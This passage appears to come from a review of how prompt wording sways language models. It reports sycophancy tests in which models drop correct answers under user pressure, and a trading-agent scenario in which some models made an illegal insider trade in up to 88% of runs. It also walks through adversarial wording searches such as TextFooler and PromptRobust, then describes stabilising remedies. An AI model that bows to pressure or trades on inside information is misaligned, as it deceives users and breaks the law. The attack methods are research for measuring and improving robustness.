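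Three base prompts are enough to show that wording sometimes affects measured sycophancy, but too few to show how often. Repeating a prompt 20 times gives a precise score for that prompt but no information about others. The 26 variations and three tests also produced 78 comparisons, of which about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. The clearest effect came from making the question hypothetical, and it may not be a flip in the strict sense because a hypothetical question isn't quite the same request as a real one.

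More focused studies have found both stable and unstable results. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared several kinds of pressure on a model to change its answer, with three further paraphrases of each. Results varied 2.1 times as much between kinds of pressure as between paraphrases of the same kind. The two strongest kinds kept their order, but the ranking of the weaker ones was partly unclear. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tests sycophancy around African-language content. One of its results for Qwen3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, fell from 70.8% to 4.2% under a closely related wording.

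Such a drop can also come from a flaw in the paraphrases. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a test in which a user disputes the model's answer. With the original wording, 0.9% of replies seemed to abandon the answer, compared with 25% to 30% for three of the paraphrases. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider, and models responded to the premise instead. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed might say that it had no friends. Depending on the model, such replies made up 50% to 99% of those that seemed to abandon the answer.

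### The insider-trading scenario

Safety tests also examine what a model does when it can take actions. In a scenario published by Scheurer and colleagues, the model works as a trading agent for a struggling company and receives a tip about an unannounced merger, which would make buying the shares illegal. *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, a post from the Aithos Foundation, describes testing seven models from 2024 and 2025 on 36 versions of this scenario, running each version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

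GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude 4 Sonnet never made the illegal trade. The other four models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen families, varied widely. Three of them made the trade 0% of the time in one version and between 70% and 88% of the time in another.

The cleanest comparison changed only the name of the company that the model worked for, which has no bearing on whether the trade is legal. Llama 3.3 70B made the trade in 43.0% of runs for Meridian Partners, 53.0% for Granite Capital, 77.3% for WhiteStone Inc and 88.3% for Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs, each figure has a margin of error of at most about 6 points, so chance can't explain the 45-point gap between the lowest and highest.

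The full rewrites are weaker evidence, partly because they change details of the scenario as well as the wording. In the published example, a loss of 7% became 8%, and the tip about a merger became one about an acquisition to be announced the next day. The agent's name changed from Alpha to Gekko, the name of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*, and a model might well respond to that association. The widest gaps also come from comparing the highest and lowest results among many versions, and that range tends to grow as researchers add versions.

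### More wordings or more runs

If the Aithos researchers had used only one company name, they could have reported a rate of 43% or 88% for the same model, depending on the name, each with a small margin of error. That margin would reflect only how precisely they measured one wording. Running the same prompt more times would not reveal how much the rate varies between wordings.

Suppose a researcher tests *k* randomly chosen wordings with *n* runs each. The variance of the average rate is approximately

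*B*/*k* + *W*/(*kn*)

where *B* is the variance between wordings and *W* the average variance between runs of the same wording. The rates for the four company names have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With one wording and 300 runs, the standard error of the average is therefore also about 21 points. With 30 wordings and ten runs each, it falls to about 5 points for the same total number of runs. Four names give only a rough estimate of *B*, but for a fixed total number of runs, the formula favours more wordings whenever *B* is above zero.

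GPT-5 made no illegal trades in any of the 36 versions, but other wordings could still lead to them. If about 8% of all reasonable wordings led to frequent violations, a random sample of 36 would miss all of those wordings one time in twenty. The 36 versions were not a random sample, and someone deliberately searching for a failure would not choose wordings at random either.

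## Deliberate searches for wordings that change the answer

A researcher can also search for the wording that most damages a model's answers. This search produces an *adversarial example*, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, define as an input with a small but intentionally worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. For language models that sort texts into categories, *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) defines it as an edited sentence that keeps its meaning but gets the wrong label.

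### Average and worst-case wording

Let *A*(*x*) be the set of allowed wordings of a question *x*, and let *q*(*x*′) be the share of users who choose the wording *x*′. The loss *ℓ*(*x*′) measures how badly the model does on that wording. In the simplest version, it is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. Then

average loss = Σ *q*(*x*′) *ℓ*(*x*′), summed over the wordings in *A*(*x*)

worst-case loss = max *ℓ*(*x*′), taken over the same wordings

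If customers use the ten headphones wordings equally often and the chatbot gets eight of them right, the average loss is 0.2 and the worst-case loss is 1. The worst-case loss doesn't depend on *q*, so a wording that one customer in a million would type counts as much as the most common one. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, use "adversarial risk" for the worst-case loss averaged over many inputs. They point out that the edited inputs may not resemble those a model normally receives. They also describe a related measure, the size of the smallest change that alters the label.

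The worst case over a fixed list of wordings can be found without a search, by testing every wording. For example, Faghih and colleagues report the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording, which is one minus the worst-case loss averaged over their questions. A search uses the model's responses to decide which wording to try next, so it can find failures that a fixed list of the same length would miss.

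### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow and colleagues worked with images, where the argument is easiest to follow. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness *x*ᵢ of each pixel by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results, and that nobody may change any pixel by more than a small amount ε. The most damaging change raises every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel with a negative weight by ε, or does the reverse to push the score down. The score then moves by

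ε Σ |*w*ᵢ| = ε*mn*

where *n* is the number of pixels and *m* the average size of a weight. No pixel changes by more than ε, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

With 1,000 pixels, weights of 0.5 or −0.5 and ε = 0.01, changes chosen to push the score in one direction move it by 5, which is enough to reverse a margin of 4. If the signs of the changes are random, the increases and decreases mostly cancel, so the score typically moves by about ε*m*√*n*, or 0.16, far too little to reverse that margin. A model can therefore be very stable under random changes and still fail under chosen ones of the same size.

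Goodfellow and colleagues tested a simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from white to black, which left the digits readable. Neural networks aren't linear, so the researchers used the gradient instead of the weights to find which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images they made this way. Training it on images with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training a similar network on images altered using the gradient reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

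Researchers disagree about whether near-linear behaviour explains why neural networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the tested networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to adversarial examples, which contradicts the assumption of near-linearity. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews rival explanations. One is that networks learn features that predict the right label but that a small change can easily disturb. The arithmetic for a linear classifier holds regardless, as does the difference it shows between random and chosen changes.

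### Replacing words until the label changes

This method doesn't carry over directly to text, because nobody can make a word 1% different. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a researcher could shift those numbers slightly, but the shifted list usually wouldn't match any token. Readers also notice a replaced word, but may not notice a slightly brighter pixel. Researchers therefore have to decide which edits to allow based on meaning instead of size.

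Trying every combination is rarely possible. A sentence with ten replaceable words and ten substitutes for each has 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, versions. Most programs take a shortcut and change one word at a time, keeping whichever change helps most. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built to test ordinary text classifiers, works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the classifier's score for the correct label falls. The words with the largest falls matter most.
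2. Take the most important word, skipping common ones such as "the", and list up to 50 words with similar meanings.
3. Discard substitutes that are a different part of speech or that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much, as measured by a separate program.
4. If any remaining substitute changes the label, keep the one closest in meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

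The program needs only the classifier's scores, not access to its inner workings. In one film review, it replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the label switched between negative and positive.

Jin and colleagues also ran a version that replaced the same share of words but picked them at random instead of by importance. The table gives BERT's accuracy on 1,000 texts for each task.

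| Task | Original text | Important words replaced | Random words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| News topic | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

For the film reviews, TextFooler changed about one word in six, or three in a typical 20-word review, and queried BERT 166 times per review. Most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing which words to replace. But the version that picked words at random still chose the most harmful substitute for each one, so BERT's accuracy would probably be higher than 68.3% if a person picked the synonyms without looking at its scores.

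Many of these edits would fail a careful check of meaning. Two people labelled 100 pairs of original and edited texts for each of two tasks. The original and edited versions got the same label 92% of the time for film reviews and 85% of the time for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The film-review edits came from a search against an older network, not BERT. Jin and colleagues list typical faults, such as "testify the ransom money" for "shows the ransom money". Replacing "kid" with "girl" can also change the right answer, because a sentence about a kid running doesn't establish that a girl is running.

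Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, examined two leading synonym searches and found that the edits often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the limits enough to preserve meaning and grammar, the searches' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who replaced words to fool a classifier also introduced grammatical errors, in 34.7% of the texts.

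### Misspellings and paraphrases in early dialogue systems

A dialogue system has no fixed list of labels, so it is harder to tell when an edit has succeeded. In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) call this an open problem and instead measure how much the replies change.

They tested two systems, one trained on Reddit discussions of films and the other on Reddit discussions of politics. For each system, they chose 20 base sentences and made 1,000 versions of each sentence by removing, replacing or inserting a character. They also wrote six paraphrases of each sentence. They compared the edited sentences with the originals, and the new replies with the original replies, using three automatic measures of similarity. The table gives the results for the measure that runs from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more similar texts.

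| System | Edit | Similarity of messages | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Character | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Films | Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Politics | Character | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Politics | Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In all four cases, the replies changed more than the messages did. In one example, the film system answered "Inside Out is really funny" by calling the film hilarious. When the message was missing one letter ("Insde Out is really funny"), the reply began "i didn't really find it funny".

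That example is clearly a flip, but the averages in the table don't show how common such flips were. Two replies that praise a film in different words can have a low similarity, while "I found it funny" and "I didn't find it funny" share most of their words and would probably score high. The systems also picked their replies from a stock of existing ones, so a slight change in how they scored those replies could bring up a completely different text. To interpret a similarity of 0.67, a reader would need to know how similar two suitable replies to the same message normally are.

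Some of the paraphrases were also faulty. "Did you like Mad Max the movie?" became "How did you find Max Mad the movie?", which scrambles the title. The reply to the original question called the film "okay and very decent". The reply to the paraphrase called it a favourite and praised its portrayal of a mother whose son is a sociopath, which isn't the plot of Mad Max. The paper uses the term "adversarial examples", but Henderson and colleagues averaged over all their edits rather than searching for the most harmful ones, so their results don't measure the worst case.

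### Edits that should change the reply

Niu and Bansal also chose their edits before seeing the system's output, but they included edits that ought to change the reply. The earlier account of their Ubuntu support system covered only generated paraphrases and negation, and the next table gives all seven edits. The score is activity F1, which compares the technical verbs in the system's replies with those in the human replies. It combines the share of the system's verbs that also appear in the human replies with the share of the human verbs that the system produced. The system scored 5.94 out of 100 on unedited messages.

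| Edit | Should the reply change? | Score before further training | Score after training on this edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | No | 6.10 | 6.47 |
| Drop common words such as "the" | No | 5.49 | 6.23 |
| Replace words and phrases from a paraphrase list | No | 5.38 | 6.39 |
| Paraphrase with a neural network | No | 4.25 | 5.89 |
| Add grammatical errors | No | 5.60 | 5.93 |
| Negate the first verb | Yes | 6.06 | 5.01 |
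| Replace a word with its opposite | Yes | 5.85 | 5.43 |

Four of the five harmless edits lowered the score, which shows over-sensitivity. The fifth, swapping words, did not, though it slightly lowered a second system's score, from 5.67 to 5.49. The original system also showed over-stability. Replacing words with their opposites barely changed its score, even though changing "install" to "uninstall" should have made the original human reply a poor match.

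The drop to 4.25 partly reflects flaws in the paraphrases. Human raters gave them 3.26 out of 5 for how well they matched the original, and some lost essential words. For example, "Download latest compat-wireless and compile" became "download latest and compile", which leaves out what to download.

A steady F1 score also doesn't mean that the system gave the same replies. Niu and Bansal measured how similar the replies were before and after each edit. The similarity was 0.69 after negation and 0.66 after replacing words with their opposites, compared with 0.71 after swapping neighbouring words. Reversing a message's meaning changed the replies only slightly more than swapping neighbouring words did, so the system apparently couldn't distinguish the two kinds of edit.

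Other researchers also reported over-stability in dialogue systems. In 2019, Sankar and colleagues found that systems that generate replies rarely reacted to most changes to the earlier conversation, according to *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding* (Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues, 2020). Ghosal and colleagues reached a different conclusion for models that label the emotion or intent of each message.

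### Training on the edited messages

Niu and Bansal then trained the system further on the edits. For harmless edits, they paired each edited message with the original human reply, so the system learned to answer both versions the same way.

That would be the wrong lesson for a negated message. For edits that change the meaning, they used a loss with two parts:

*L* = −Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) + α Σ max(0, *M* + log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *a*ᵢ) − log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ))

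Here *s*ᵢ is the original message, *a*ᵢ the edited one and *t*ᵢ the reply to the original. The first part rewards the system for giving that reply a high probability after the original message. (The published formula omits the minus sign that a loss requires.) The second part adds a penalty unless the reply's log probability is at least *M* lower after the edited message. *M* was 0.1, and the weight α was 1. If the log probability is −20.00 after the original message and −20.05 after the negated one, the penalty is 0.05. If the second figure is −21, the penalty is zero.

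A trained system already gives the human reply a higher probability after the original message, so the penalty would nearly always be zero. Niu and Bansal therefore used the system's own current reply in the second part. That reply changes during training, which gives the system new cases to learn from.

The last column of the table shows that the training raised scores on all five harmless edits and lowered them on the two that reverse the meaning, where the aim is a lower match with the old reply. Training on all the harmless edits together also raised the score on unedited messages from 5.94 to 6.74. Raters compared 100 replies from this system with the original system's and preferred the new one 49% of the time and the old one 28%.

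The improvement on unedited messages may not have come from reducing over-sensitivity. Training on swapped words raised that score to 6.42, although swapped words hadn't hurt the system before. The edited messages may have helped only as extra, slightly varied training data. Raters also preferred the old system to the one trained on negation alone, by 41% to 34%. Even with a score of 6.74 out of 100, the system's technical verbs rarely matched those of the human helpers.

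### Searches against large language models

Later researchers turned the same methods on language models that follow written instructions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, searched for harmful edits to the instruction instead of the text it applies to. For an instruction *P*, an edit δ from the allowed set *C*, and a collection of texts *x* with correct answers *y*, they looked for

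max over δ in *C* of Σ *ℓ*(*P* + δ, *x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over the whole collection. A single edit therefore has to do harm across many texts. In the shop's case, this would be like finding a typo in the system prompt that makes the chatbot answer many customers wrongly.

Researchers tested 4,788 prompts with seven methods, on tasks from judging film reviews to mathematics. The most damaging method replaced words with others that fit the context. It lowered performance by an average of 33% of its original value. (Their paper's introduction gives 39%, but the results section and its tables give 33%.) TextFooler lowered performance by 31%, and two methods that add typos lowered it by 21% and 17%. Two other methods added random characters or phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of the instruction.

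The average loss was 69% for Vicuna 13B, 51% for Llama 2 13B, 18% for ChatGPT and 8% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure isn't comparable with the others. Searching for edits against GPT-4 would have cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues tested it on the edits they had found for ChatGPT. The 8% therefore measures how well those edits transferred, not how much GPT-4 could lose to edits found by searching against it.

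In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write ten paraphrases of each whole request, worded as users would write them, and people checked and corrected the results. A judge model then compared the tested model's reply to each paraphrase with GPT-4 Turbo's and estimated the chance that it was better. A score of 50% means the two models are equally good.

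For each request, the researchers took the lowest of the 11 scores, then averaged these lowest scores over all requests. Llama 2 70B scored 29.2% on average, 9.4% on the worst wordings and 54.9% on the best. The researchers also calculated what the results would have been with fewer wordings.

| Wordings per request | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 21.0% | 37.3% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 42.0% |
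| 5 | 14.0% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 11.2% | 52.2% |
| 11 | 9.4% | 54.9% |

The worst score was still falling by about half a point per wording as the last wordings were added, so 9.4% is only the lowest score for this list, and the model could score lower on other wordings.

Part of the gap between the worst and best scores is probably noise. The scores for a single request had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. With that much spread, whatever its cause, the highest and lowest of 11 scores will typically be about 50 points apart, and the observed gap was 45. Some of the spread could come from chance differences between replies or verdicts. Without repeated runs of the same wording, it is impossible to tell how much the wording caused.

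Noise would also help explain why nobody could predict the worst wording. Cao and colleagues tried to predict it from the model's familiarity with the text and from its internal representations, but neither helped much. They also asked the models which of two wordings would lead to a better reply. Even when the choice was between the best and worst wordings, Llama 2 70B chose correctly only 59% of the time, and the other models were close to 50%.

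Different models also did badly on different wordings, and any tendency for a wording to be bad for every model was weak. Cao and colleagues measured agreement between the models' rankings of the wordings with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 for identical rankings, and describe the values within model families as moderate or strong. But random rankings give an average *W* of 1 divided by the number of models, so chance alone would produce 0.5 for the two Gemma models, and the observed value was 0.55. *W* can be converted to the average correlation between rankings, which is expected to be 0 for random rankings. This correlation is about 0.16 for the three Llama models, 0.10 for the Gemma models and 0.11 for all seven models.

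### Newer models and harmless questions

More recent searches require the rewording to sound natural. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU that all its target models had answered correctly. The targets were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano and some small open models. One language model proposed rewordings, and the program kept those that most raised the target's probability of giving a particular wrong answer. A second, more capable model then checked that each rewording still meant the same as the original question. The program repeated these steps, starting each time from the best rewordings so far.

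The second model approved a rewording only if each version implied the other, nothing essential was added or missing, and the right answer stayed the same. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" could become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Liang and colleagues report that their search caused wrong answers more often than earlier methods did and almost never changed the meaning. Long-winded rewordings with varied vocabulary were the most likely to succeed.

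Searches like this need an especially accurate checker. Faulty paraphrases are already more common among flips than in a test set as a whole, and a search makes them more common still by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that produce wrong answers. Liang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving the checker the correct answer and by comparing its judgments with those of people, who largely agreed.

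Larger models aren't immune either, since the paraphraser that Yu and colleagues trained to cause errors also led GPT-5 to wrong answers.

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 without searching for wordings that change the answer. They applied everyday edits to six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy that any edit in each group caused. The table gives these drops in percentage points, averaged over the benchmarks.

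| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level edits | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures are less strict worst cases than those of Cao and colleagues, because Romanou and colleagues chose the worst type of edit for a whole benchmark rather than the worst wording of each question. If two types of edit each turned correct answers into wrong ones on a different 5% of the questions, their method would give a drop of 5 points, while using the worst wording of each question would give a drop of 10.

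Word-level edits lowered accuracy more than paraphrases did for every model in the table. For Llama 3.1 8B, extra characters and added phrases lowered it even further. The researchers suggest that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by putting them in more standard language. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. Still, edits not tailored to these models lowered the accuracy of even the most capable ones by several points.

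### What a search can say about ordinary users

Zhu and colleagues argue that their searches are relevant to everyday use. They say their edits imitate the typos, synonyms and turns of phrase that users produce by accident, and at least 85% of the people they asked found the edited prompts acceptable. But users may rarely make the typos that people find acceptable, and a search picks out the few most harmful typos from the thousands that are plausible in a paragraph.

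Their transfer experiment gives a better idea of what untargeted edits do. Users don't adapt their typos to a particular model, so an edit found by searching against one model is closer to an ordinary edit when it is tested on another. Typos chosen to harm three other models lowered ChatGPT's performance by only 3% to 4% with one typo method, and by 1% or less with the other. The best word replacements still lowered it by 6% to 18%. Results varied widely from prompt to prompt, and some transferred edits improved performance. This suggests that searched typos are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary users' edits, while searched synonyms may be a somewhat better one.

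Liang and colleagues raise a different objection to earlier searches, that prompts full of gibberish or prompts that subtly change the question reveal little about how a model will behave in real use. They therefore accept only fluent rewordings with the same meaning. This makes the examples more realistic but doesn't show that they are common. Liang and colleagues expect harmful rewordings to be rare, which is why they need a search to find them. Estimating how often users get a wrong answer requires knowing *q*, the share of users who choose each wording, which none of these searches measures.

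Cao and colleagues defend using the worst case for a different reason. They argue that users can't be expected to find the best wording, so developers should know how bad the results can get. How much this matters depends on the number of users and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one customer in 2,000 uses a wording that makes a shop's chatbot give the wrong returns policy. With 10,000 such questions a year, about five customers will get the wrong answer. The shop can put that right with an apology, but five wrong answers about chest pain would be much more serious.

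The calculation also changes if someone benefits from the error. A customer who finds a wording that makes the chatbot promise a refund can use it every time and share it with others, so that wording's share of the messages will rise above one in 2,000.

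## Ways to make answers more stable

The easiest remedies change the prompt before the model receives it. One is to rewrite every question in a standard form. The shop could use a program to turn each message into "Does the policy allow the return of [item] in [condition]?", so that both headphones questions reach the chatbot as the same text.

Sadanandan and Behzadan rewrote X-ray questions using the template "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" This lowered the flip rate on the American images by about a fifth, to 12.4%. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points. If the rewriting had turned all wordings of a question into the same string, greedy decoding would have left almost no flips. The rewritten prompts therefore probably still differed, perhaps because one kept "collapsed lung" where another had "pneumothorax".

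A template also discards anything it has no slot for. If a customer asks about opened headphones bought in a clearance sale, the shop's template may leave out the sale, and the chatbot will then give a consistent answer that ignores it. If a language model does the rewriting, it may rewrite two equivalent messages differently.

Stating the task and the allowed labels steadied most of the results described earlier, and it adds only a few tokens to the prompt. The choice of model also matters. When Pecher and colleagues switched from base models to versions trained to follow instructions, average accuracy rose by about 1% to 15% with minimal prompts and by 6% to 21% with instruction prompts. They caution that some of this gain may come from the models having seen the test questions in training.

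### Voting over paraphrases

A service can also write several wordings of a customer's message, run the chatbot on each and return the most common label. If each of five wordings independently gets the right answer with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.7, the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.17, so the vote is right 84% of the time. For *p* = 0.4, it is right only 32% of the time, because the vote strengthens whichever answer is already more common.

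A model's answers to different wordings of a question are not independent, since a hard question tends to be hard in every wording. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of being right on any wording of 60% of the questions, and a 0.4 chance on the other 40%. Its average is still 0.7. Voting raises accuracy on the first group to 99% but lowers it on the second to 32%, so overall accuracy is 72%, a gain of 2 points instead of the 14 it would be if the answers were independent.

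Voting can make answers more stable while making them less accurate. If a chatbot has a 40% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly (*p* = 0.4), two customers who each get a single reply will disagree 48% of the time. If each customer instead gets the majority answer from a separate set of five replies, they will disagree 43% of the time, but each will be more likely to get the wrong answer.

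Faghih and colleagues' results fit this arithmetic. Across 13 models and four benchmarks, the majority label was right more often than the answer to the original wording in only eight of 52 comparisons, and by more than one percentage point in only five. Using the majority label lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on SimpleQA from 19.8% to 16.3%. The model rarely answered these questions correctly, so a correct answer to one wording was easily outvoted.

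Faulty paraphrases caused some of the losses. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase of the GSM8K problems, voting beat the original wording for seven of the 13 models, compared with one or two without this check (the paper's tables differ). Voting also requires the service to pay for five replies and the paraphrasing.

### Asking the model to paraphrase first

Faghih and colleagues tried a variant that needs only one prompt. They asked the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to work out what the user wants, and give a single answer. They tested this on part of SimpleQA. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures and leave out questions the model didn't attempt.

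| Model | Correct, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of attempts correct, before | Share of attempts correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 19% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 45% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 21% | 16% |
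| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 17% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 5% | 5% |

Six of the seven models got more questions right, which the researchers count as an improvement. But all six also gave more wrong answers, and for most the increase in wrong answers was far larger. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 3 more correct answers and 29 more wrong ones per 100 questions. The main effect was apparently that models said "I don't know" less often. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions and got a larger share of them right. Only GPT-4.1 came close to giving more correct answers without adding wrong ones. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether two customers who worded a question differently would have got matching answers more often.

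### Calibration with an empty input

A model may lean towards one label before it has read the text it is supposed to classify. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed measuring this lean by running the prompt with an empty string in place of the text, and then correcting for it. Pecher and colleagues describe the aim as making the labels equally probable for the empty input. For a yes/no label, the correction amounts to a subtraction:

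calibrated margin = margin with the text − margin with the empty input

Suppose the same customer message gets a margin of 1.5 with one version of the shop's instructions and −0.2 with another, so the chatbot answers yes with the first and no with the second. With an empty message, the margins are 1.0 and −0.7. Subtracting these from the original margins leaves 0.5 for both versions, so the chatbot answers yes with either.

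The method is much less suited to changes in the customer's own wording. Both customers' messages follow the same instructions, so both margins get the same correction and the distance between them stays the same. If the margins are 0.8 and 0.3 and the empty input has a margin of 0.5, calibration changes them to 0.3 and −0.2, which creates a flip because the margins now have opposite signs.

In tests by Pecher and colleagues, calibration helped slightly less, and less consistently, than adding two examples per class. With Llama 3.1 8B, it was 1.5% better than the examples on film reviews and 8% worse on news. Using both brought little further improvement. Calibration also requires answers that begin with the label, and access to the label probabilities, which many chat services don't provide. A related method, adding a long string of "unknown" tokens to the prompt, often lowered accuracy,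 sometimes below chance.

### Random masking and certificates

Randomised smoothing is a kind of voting that comes with a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. For images, the program adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. For text, it can hide words instead.

Take a message of *L* words. The program makes many copies, each with *k* randomly chosen words visible and the rest masked, and the model labels every copy. If someone replaces *d* words of the message, only the copies that show at least one of those words can change. Their share is

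Δ = 1 − C(*L* − *d*, *k*) / C(*L*, *k*)

If a share *p* of all possible copies get a yes, at least *p* − Δ still get one after the edit, so the majority label can't change as long as *p* − Δ is above one half.

"Can I return headphones if I've opened the box?" has nine words. If each copy shows only two of them, replacing one word affects 2/9 of the copies, or 22%. If 80% of the copies get a yes, at least 58% still do after the edit, whichever word changes and whatever replaces it. Replacing two words affects 42% of the copies, which could leave only 38% with a yes, less than half, so the certificate covers only one replaced word.

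The drawback is that the model has to answer from two words out of nine. With five words visible, one replacement affects 56% of the copies, so no certificate is possible even if every copy agrees. Running all the copies also takes a lot of computation, so in practice the program tests a random sample, and the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

A certificate of this kind doesn't cover added words, deleted words or a paraphrase of the whole sentence. It applies to the result of the vote, not to the chatbot's ordinary replies, and it doesn't guarantee that the label is right. It also covers one-word replacements that change the meaning. For example, it guarantees the same answer when "opened" is replaced with "lost", even though a shop may well treat a lost box differently from an opened one.

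### Fine-tuning a few layers

Training can make a model less sensitive to phrasing. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* describes an attempt to do this with MedGemma 4B. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside them. The researchers added these matrices to layers 15 to 19 of the model's 34 because the feature that responds to phrasing was in layer 17. The matrices equaled 0.1% of the model's parameters, and the researchers trained them on 500 pairs of equivalent yes/no questions about X-rays.

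Let *p* be the model's probabilities for yes and no on the original question, *q* those on the paraphrase, and *y* the correct answer. The loss for each pair was

½ [*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*)] − λ [ln *p*(*y*) + ln *q*(*y*)]

Here *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same. The first part penalises disagreement between the wordings, and the second penalises wrong answers. The weight λ was 1.

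For "yes" probabilities of 0.57 and 0.45, like those of the two headphones questions earlier, the first part is only 0.03. If yes is correct, the second part is 1.36, so training mostly pushes the model towards the correct answer. When the researchers trained with the first part alone, the model soon answered "Yes" to every question. Its answers to the two wordings then always agreed, but its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

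With the full loss, the number of flips on 158 American test questions fell from 23 (14.6%) to 7 (4.4%), and the average change in margin between wordings fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy dropped from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. That drop could be chance, but 158 questions are too few to rule out a real drop of several points.

On 250 Spanish questions, which the training had not included, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. (The later figures can't come from a single run on all 250, since 7.8% of 250 is 19.5 questions.)

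The choice of layers did not depend on where the feature was. In a comparison on 355 other questions, training layers 0 to 10 reduced the average change in margin from 1.87 to 0.26, training layers 15 to 19 reduced it to 0.38, and training layers 25 to 33 reduced it to 0.70. All three versions removed every flip in that set.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested a version with all 34 layers trained. Each cell of the table gives the share of paraphrases that flipped the answer, then the accuracy.

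| Model | United States | Spain | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B, untuned | 6.7% / 88.3% | 13.1% / 59.0% | 12.7% / 57.2% |
| Layers 15 to 19 trained | 4.2% / 89.9% | 7.5% / 82.1% | 8.5% / 74.7% |
| All layers trained | 3.3% / 84.3% | 10.3% / 40.0% | 5.8% / 53.5% |

On the Vietnamese images, the model with all its layers trained was the most stable in the table but was right only about half the time. The accuracies may be unreliable, though. In a later note on its tests of commercial models, SAIL Lab, the group behind PSF-Med, says its earlier scripts had set every reference answer to "yes". That would explain why GPT-5 mini scored only 5.6% on the Spanish questions, far worse than guessing. The lab doesn't say in the note whether the same fault affected the accuracies of the fine-tuned models. It wouldn't affect the flip rates, which don't depend on the reference answers.

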